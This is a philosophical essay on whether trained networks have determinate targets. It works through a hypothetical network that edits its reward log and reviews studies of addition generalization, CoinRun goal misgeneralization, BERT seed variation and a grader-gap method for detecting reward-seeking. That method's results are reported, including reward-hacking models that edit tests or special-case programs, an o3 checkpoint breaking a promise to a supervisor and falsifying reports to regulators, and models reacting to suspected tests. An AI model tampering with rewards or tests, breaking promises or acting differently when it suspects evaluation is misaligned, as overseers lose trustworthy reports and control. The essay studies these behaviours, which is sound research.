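A falcon heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes direction when the prey moves. Both features describe systems that succeed, but a machine that always overshoots its mark and never recovers can still have a goal. Israel Scheffler gives the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is trying to catch a mouse, but its crouching fits other goals equally well.

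Tugby shows that we can't define what the cat is trying to get by what it would do if a mouse appeared, because this leads to the same kinds of counterexample as the simple conditional analysis of fragility. The cat might lose interest in the mouse if its owner offered it salmon just as the mouse appeared. It would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't crouching there to get cream. If we add that the cat would catch the mouse unless an obstacle prevented it, we have to say what an obstacle is, and defining it as anything that prevents the catch makes the claim trivial.

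Persistence is still useful when reading the log because it draws attention to what the network does when an attempt fails. Suppose the software shows the network both numbers after every action, and the network interprets them correctly.

| What happens | If the target is the calculated reward | If the target is the log entry |
|---|---|---|
| The log now reads 1 but the calculated reward is still 0 | It looks for another way to raise the calculated reward | It stops |
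| The calculated reward reaches 1, but another program resets the log to 0 | It stops | It edits the log again |
| The log becomes read-only before the edit | It repairs the program or tampers with the tests | It looks for a way to unlock the log |

A dispositionalist can use these differences without giving up premise 3, since a frozen network's policy already includes its response to each message. The edit missed its target if the network would treat the unchanged reward as a problem to solve. This test doesn't assume which of the two numbers the network was targeting.

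Correcting an error is better evidence of a system's target than giving up. Lowell Nissen describes someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. Similarly, a network that stops after editing the log might have had the calculated reward as its target but found no way to raise it. Douglas Ehring describes a bird of prey that tries to kill its victims but systematically only wounds them. If the bird never adjusts its strike, it behaves like a bird whose goal is to wound, so persistence in such a system doesn't show whether it is missing one target or hitting another.

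Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property, or "power", directed at an outcome whether or not the outcome ever happens. On this view, a system's goal explains what it would do, rather than consisting in it. This easily allows for failure, but two people who agree that the network has such a power could still disagree about whether the power is directed at the log or at the calculated reward. Tugby also acknowledges that it is unclear whether a power can be directed at something impossible. A network whose target was the weight update would have had an impossible target ever since its developers froze it.

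### Taking the standard from training

Another way to allow for failure is to look at where a system came from. Tugby uses the example of the heart, whose goal is to beat because hearts spread through natural selection by beating. A heart too damaged to beat still has that goal, and is failing at it. Teleosemantics, developed by Ruth Millikan and others, extends this approach to mental states. On this view, what a state represents or aims at depends on how earlier states of its kind came to spread or survive through their effects.

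For a network, the corresponding process is training. Elliott Sober distinguishes what a process selects from what it selects *for*, using a toy that sorts balls by size. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Our network's training strengthened behavior that led to high log entries, but it clearly did so because of the calculated reward, not the log entries. The edit was therefore a failure, and would be one even if the network went on editing the log forever.

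#### Training selected the candidates together

History separates the log from the other candidates only because the log was a side effect, while each of the others helped to cause the next. A working program passed the tests, so the grader approved it, which raised the calculated reward and caused the weight update. In that sense, at least, training selected for all the other candidates.

Fodor raised this problem for teleosemantics with the example of frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, these were usually flies, so frogs that snapped at them ate well whether we describe the target as a fly or as a small dark moving thing. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake under the first description but succeeded under the second.

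Defenders choose in different ways. Millikan looks for the condition that explains how snapping benefited the frog, which is that the object was food. Karen Neander looks at what the frog's visual system evolved to detect, which she takes to be a small, dark, moving thing. These approaches could also give different results for a network. Neander's might identify whatever features the network learned to recognize as signs that a program would pass the tests.

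On Millikan's approach, the target depends on what we count as the benefit. The update would have strengthened the network's behavior whenever the calculated reward was high, even if the program didn't work. That suggests the target is the calculated reward, but the same reasoning would give that target to every network trained this way, including one that reliably gives up reward to finish the task. Similarly, it would give every organ the goal of spreading genes. A defender can reply that a heart's function is its particular contribution, pumping blood. By that standard, the coding network's function might be to write working programs, since that is how it earned its reward. A teleosemanticist then needs a reason to choose one of these effects over the other, and a training record in which working programs and high reward always occurred together doesn't provide one.

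#### Identical weights with different histories

If history determines a target, two networks with the same weights could have different targets, even without an improbable coincidence. Suppose two developers train copies of a network on the same tasks, with the same random numbers and hardware. The first developer's software uses the calculated reward directly in each update. The second developer's software writes the reward to a log and uses the logged value. The logged value always matches the calculated one, so every update is the same and the final weights are identical.

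In the second developer's training, the log entry helped cause every update. The reasoning that made the first network's edit a failure could therefore make the same edit a success for the second network. Yet the two networks would respond identically to every input, including news that the calculated reward was still 0, so their weights would not determine what each was aiming at.

Defenders of teleosemantics have met this objection in a more extreme form. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him, the Swampman. Millikan accepts that the Swampman would have no beliefs or intentions at first, because it has no history. She regards her theory as an account of what beliefs and intentions really are, like the chemical account of water, so intuitions about bizarre cases don't refute it. Defenders can add that malfunction requires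 a history, since a lump of tissue that formed by chance in the shape of a damaged heart isn't failing to do anything.

Tugby reports that Nagel and the others who relied on plasticity and persistence, by contrast, regard goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property of a system's organization, which even a system that arose by accident could have. They also don't think a designer's intentions are decisive. Rosenblueth and Wiener point out that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people even though its designer intended otherwise.

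Which view is better may depend on why we are asking. A developer who wants to predict what the two networks will do gains nothing by distinguishing their targets, because the networks will behave identically. Even if teleosemantics is right, the dispositionalist could still be correct that a frozen network's target is determinate before any divergent episode takes place, since its training history is as fixed as its weights. But the target would be determined by that history rather than by the weights.

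### When addition breaks down

We can also ask whether a real model has failed at one thing or succeeded at another. In an October 2026 study, Barman and colleagues trained language models on 50,000 addition problems each, with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The last two models in the table had extra help. One used special inputs and outputs for numbers, and the other had labels marking each digit's position.

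| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| OPT-125M, special number format | 6 digits | 100% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, position labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

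Some of the other models had not mastered addition even at the trained lengths. Without extra help, GPT-2 small reached 30% and OPT-125M 36%. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule should keep following it on longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually. They take the sudden collapse as a sign that the models learned patterns tied to the training range.

The models might have been trying to add and failing, or they might have been successfully computing something like quus, which matches addition only for numbers up to a certain size. The second description always fits in a trivial sense, because each model gave a fixed answer to each problem and so computed some function perfectly. But that doesn't show that the model was aiming at that function, just as the changed log doesn't show that the network was aiming at the log.

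A pattern in the wrong answers would make the quus-like description more informative. Suppose a model trained on six-digit numbers adds only the last six digits of longer ones. It would answer 5 when asked for 1,000,002 + 1,000,003, and we could predict its other answers the same way. The main accuracy figures can't reveal such a pattern, because this answer lowers them just as much as a random wrong number would.

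Barman and colleagues also looked inside the Llama model, using sums of numbers below 1,000. After ordinary training, a probe could read the last digits of the two numbers being added with 87% and 98% accuracy, but it could read the last digit of their sum with only 12.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. After additional training on the structure of numbers, the probe's accuracy on the sum's last digit rose to 84.8%, but the model's accuracy on sums three or four digits beyond the training range was still only 0.1%. So the model could represent part of the answer to a short sum without having a procedure that worked for long ones.

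Longer problems also test whether a model can read longer numbers, as Barman and colleagues acknowledge. A model that misread a number and then added correctly would be like someone who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark, and it would make sense to call its answer failed addition. Qwen3-0.6B got none of the longer sums right without the position labels. The labels helped a great deal, although they didn't teach it to carry, so misaligned digits are a plausible source of some errors. But training with the labels produced a different set of weights, so the improvement doesn't show what the original model was trying to do.

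A model can also get the right answer without following the rule it was given. In a separate test, Barman and colleagues gave larger models an explicit step-by-step rule for addition and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those 90. At 35 digits, it got 39% of the sums right, even though it had been given the rule.

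The replies to the error problem don't give the trained models a definite target for long sums. The models' answers to easy sums fit addition, but they also fit every function that differs from addition only beyond the training range. Their training history doesn't favor one of these functions either, because it included no sums beyond that range. Perhaps nothing in these models was aimed at any particular answer to a long sum, in which case they neither failed at addition nor succeeded at a rival function. They did fail by the experimenters' standard, but that standard comes from outside the models.

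If a model tended to correct its long answers, that would be a reason to say it had been trying to add. If it checked its first answer with a calculator and replaced it with the true sum, we could reasonably call the first answer a mistake by the model's own standard. The main addition tests scored the text models on the first number they wrote, so the models had no chance to correct their answers.

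## What have experiments on trained models shown?

The addition models mostly failed outside their training range. Some other networks still act competently outside theirs, but toward an outcome their developers did not intend. Experiments on such networks can show whether this tendency already existed when training ended.

### Networks that match in training and differ outside it

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward. In training it was always at the far right, so an agent pursuing the coin and an agent heading right would have earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but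 they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will pick up some coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, rather than because it preferred coins.

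The agents could also have been heading for a tall wall rather than simply heading right. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favored "right" for the actor, the part of the agent that chooses its moves. But the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor, had learned to value a location. Even this small agent had therefore learned two standards, and only the actor's controlled what it did after training.

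When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

The CoinRun agents behaved much the same whatever the random seed, which is the number that determines the random choices in a training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a case where the seed matters a great deal. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and in the order of the training examples. On new sentences like those in the training data, every copy scored between 83.6%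 and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that expose a shortcut, which is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the copy that scored 0% was following the shortcut every time.

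The difference is visible in the weights too. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that sorted the same 100 copies by "basin", a region of weight settings that all do well on the training task, separated from other such regions by worse settings. The copies that relied on the shortcut and the copies that used grammar lay in separate basins. This result is more encouraging than Rajcic and Søgaard's attempt to read a task off the weights of their small linear networks.

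Recent studies give mixed results on how much the seed matters in general. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then moved apart. Only the larger ones later converged again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with new seeds and tested the resulting models with greedy decoding. Their scores varied about twice as much as the choice of 1,000 test questions would explain.

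By contrast, *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 language-model training runs, found that models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds, except in two runs where training error suddenly spiked. But the 100 copies of BERT also had similar accuracy on ordinary tests, so this kind of agreement is weak evidence of what models would do in divergent episodes.

These experiments support the first two premises of the dispositionalist's argument. Each BERT copy had the same weights on the ordinary test and the swapped sentences, so whatever made it fail on the swaps was already present during the ordinary test. The experiments give weaker support to the claim that networks have targets. BERT was only labeling sentences, and even the best copy got a third of the swaps wrong, so the copies did not divide cleanly into those that had learned the rule and those that hadn't.

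### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Separating a grader's approval from what users or developers want is harder than moving a coin. Højmark and colleagues did it by changing what models believed about the grader and checking whether their behavior changed too.

They began by making two copies of a model and training each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gave higher scores to code that used list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on them, because the copies might then have imitated that model. Both copies next did the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and the researchers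 calculated the grader gap:

gap = rate(f | G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate(f | G wants not-f, D wants f)

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, G is the grader, D is the other authority, and each rate is how often a copy with those beliefs uses f. The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed users, and zero for one that ignored both.

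The test includes a second authority because an earlier version without one failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from its documents that a European law required list comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and started using list comprehensions. Its behavior matched what the law required, although its target was the leadership's approval. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences blocks this inference.

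Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Using three neutral features of coding style, they compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader gap increased from the first checkpoint to the last in all three comparisons. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. But on programming tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the grader gap relative to users probably did not increase.

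Another experiment made the model choose between finishing a task and being honest. To get access to a system, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, which it then needed for the task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

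The method also identified models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks that let them get a high score by altering the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these "reward hackers" with their ordinary versions.

| Model | Behavior | Grader gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | Breaking the promise | 16 |
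| o3, late checkpoint | Breaking the promise | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, ordinary | Using list comprehensions | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reward hacker | Using list comprehensions | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, ordinary | Using list comprehensions | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, reward hacker | Using list comprehensions | 15 |

Kimi's much smaller rise matches what Redwood Research noticed in training, where Kimi took up reward-seeking more slowly and reasoned about it less openly. The documents didn't mention the tricks either model had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a general interest in satisfying the grader as well as a habit of editing tests.

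### Does the target survive the retraining?

Every figure in the table comes from a pair of altered copies, but Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions are about the original model. These conclusions hold only if the documents changed the copies' beliefs without changing their targets.

Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes side effects that are equally strong in both copies, at least when neither rate is near 0% or 100%. The early o3 checkpoint, for example, broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that so much discussion of honesty made both copies more honest.

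Subtraction can't remove a retraining effect that makes both copies more responsive to graders. Suppose a model's only goal is to help its users, but retraining on thousands of documents about what graders reward makes it start seeking a grader's approval. Each copy would then follow the grader described in its own documents, and the gap would be large even though the original model had no such target. The retraining would have acted as a fink by creating the target it was meant to detect. The rise in the gap across checkpoints is better evidence than its size at any one checkpoint, because every checkpoint was retrained on the same documents, although a late checkpoint might still be easier to influence than an early one.

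The best control used models whose targets the researchers already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, then put each through the document training. On short programming tasks, every version had its largest gaps in favor of the authority it was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader instead. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b leaned further toward the grader, so the method still detected the direction in which training had moved the model.

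The document training weakened these known targets but did not remove them. Before it, the three versions sided with their own authority in 67% to 72% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterward they did so in 37% to 46%, still about three times as often as they sided with either of the other two authorities. A target that began much weaker might have disappeared. The researchers warn that their brief training probably gave these models surface habits rather than deep preferences, so the documents might have a different effect on a target formed over a long reinforcement learning run.

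The reward hackers still cheated after the document training, though not always in the same way. One test used a programming problem with an impossible requirement. Kimi's hacker edited the test file in 13% of attempts, while ordinary Kimi never did. Counting only these edits would have missed the gpt-oss-120b hacker's tendency to cheat, because it edited the file in only 2% of attempts, no more than the ordinary version. But it wrote a special case into its program to satisfy the requirement in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the ordinary version.

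Højmark and colleagues also checked other explanations for the rising gap in o3. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often in its reasoning, so it might have followed the grader more only because it remembered the grader more. When the researchers recalculated the gap using only answers in which a model had correctly recalled someone's preference, the gap still rose. This result is less secure because, on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, the check kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The researchers also searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the documents were fake. They found one, but the search would miss any doubts that a model didn't write down.

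The researchers did not compare the original and retrained models on a wide range of unrelated prompts, which would have shown what else the documents had changed. They also can't tell whether a small gap means that a model is not seeking reward or that the documents didn't work.

Beliefs and targets may be hard to change separately. After the document training, the version of gpt-oss-120b that was meant to please OpenAI's leadership almost always recalled what the leadership wanted, but it correctly reported the European law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the documents about the law alone, it reported the law's preference correctly every time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the one it predicted the leadership would like to hear. Its answers about its beliefs therefore partly reflected its target.

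Whether the behavior of altered copies can reveal a disposition of the original is also a philosophical question. The original o3 checkpoint had no belief that graders reward list comprehensions, and perhaps no prompt could have given it one. If so, the gap shows how the network responds to a change in its weights, not how the frozen network would respond to any possible input. A dispositionalist can use this evidence directly only by claiming that the weights fix how the network would respond to tampering as well as what it would output. But retraining can also create dispositions that the original lacked, so controls are needed to show that the documents gave the network new information without creating the disposition being tested.

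### What the gap leaves open about the target

A large grader gap does not show which reward target a model has. If a copy believes that the grader rewards list comprehensions, it should expect them to bring all three of a favorable verdict, a high stored number and a larger weight update. In terms of the three-feature example, the method can separate G and R from what users or developers want, but not G from R.

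The study's definition of reward-seeking also covers two kinds of motive. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Both kinds of model would follow the grader in these experiments. They would behave differently from each other if they believed that the grader's verdict no longer had consequences, because a model that wanted approval only as a means would have no more use for it. Documents that taught this belief might therefore distinguish the two motives, but the study's documents varied only what each authority preferred.

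Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and most of their tasks were short programming problems. Their results therefore support a claim about the model's target under one input distribution.

### Tests that leave the weights alone

A researcher can avoid retraining by stating the grader's preference in the prompt. The model's answer is then part of the frozen network's own policy, so the researcher doesn't have to infer that policy from a retrained copy. Højmark and colleagues also tried this. They wrote prompts in which the grader preferred one coding style and users or the leadership preferred the other, and they swapped the preferences between runs. When they also told a model to please one authority above all, its behavior reliably showed which one, so the test could detect a preference they had given the model.

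Without that instruction, the early and late o3 checkpoints both favored the grader, whether the conflict was in the developers' part of the prompt or in the user's message. The late checkpoint did not consistently favor it more. When the conflict was in the developers' part, the grader's leads were larger in the early checkpoint. When it was in the user's message, the grader's lead over users rose from 56 points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, while its lead over the leadership fell from 50 to 48. Five other prompt-based tests also gave conflicting results about which checkpoint sought reward more.

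A newer model, GPT-5.5, was even less stable. When the conflict was in the user's message, it favored the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in the other. After the researchers added a short label that made the task look like a disguised test, it leaned slightly against the grader in both.

The researchers think that suspicion distorts these results. The late checkpoint reasoned more about who might be evaluating it and why, and a model that treats a stated preference as a trap may act against it. However, the o3 checkpoints rarely chose against the grader after writing that they had recognized a test. The late checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which would shrink its gaps whatever its target was. The researchers distrust the prompts partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow during reinforcement learning. The document method did find that growth,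 but matching their expectation supports the method less than its success with known targets and with the reward hackers does.

Results from both methods indicate that each checkpoint gives some weight to the grader's preferences, but the methods differ on which checkpoint gives more. A dispositionalist can accept both sets of results, because a network's policy may include following the grader in ordinary work and resisting the grader when a prompt looks like a trap. Keeping the weights fixed guarantees that the behavior belongs to the original network, but it does not show how the network interpreted the question.

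### Do a model's beliefs predict its choices?

All these experiments infer a target from a model's choices by assuming something about what it believes. That works only if models have beliefs stable enough to guide different choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by asking each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a secret enemy), and the results of social science experiments.

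Some questions asked how probable something was, and others asked for a decision. The researchers supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represented the model's degree of belief in each case. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log[p/(1 − p)] = α + β · log[z/(1 − z)]

where p is the probability that the model says yes, and α and β are numbers fitted to each question, with β above zero. A stronger belief must therefore always make a yes more likely. Without a restriction of this kind, one number could encode almost any pattern of behavior, and a good fit would mean little.

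They then estimated z from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Asking such a model for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all its other answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The experiments also tested whether wording mattered. A bet that wins two points if a patient has a disease and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above one third. The same threshold applies to testing for the disease if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. The strongest models treated the two descriptions almost alike, a better result than earlier studies of wording would suggest, at least for decisions of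 this kind.

This makes it more reasonable to explain a capable model's choices by its beliefs, and so to ask what target those beliefs serve. It doesn't show that the models had targets of their own, because many of the prompts stated the penalty for each mistake or the payoff of each bet, and a model that acted correctly on these instructions was pursuing a goal the researchers had given it. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a weaker model that was reluctant to bet was irrational or just avoiding risk, which is a small instance of the problem of separating a planner from a reward.

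The study also bears on whether a model's beliefs come from its weights or from a particular conversation. The researchers had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, so the beliefs came partly from the weights and partly from the context. If targets work the same way, freezing the weights would determine only some of what a network pursues in a given conversation.

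A similar test for targets would use some of a model's choices to estimate how strongly it favors the grader, then predict its other choices. The three coding features in the study by Højmark and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. In the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker and the versions with known targets, the authorities the model favored most on one feature were usually those it favored most on the others, as would happen if a single preference explained all three. But each comparison used only three pairs of authorities, and for ordinary Kimi K2.5 the gaps were too small to show a clear pattern.
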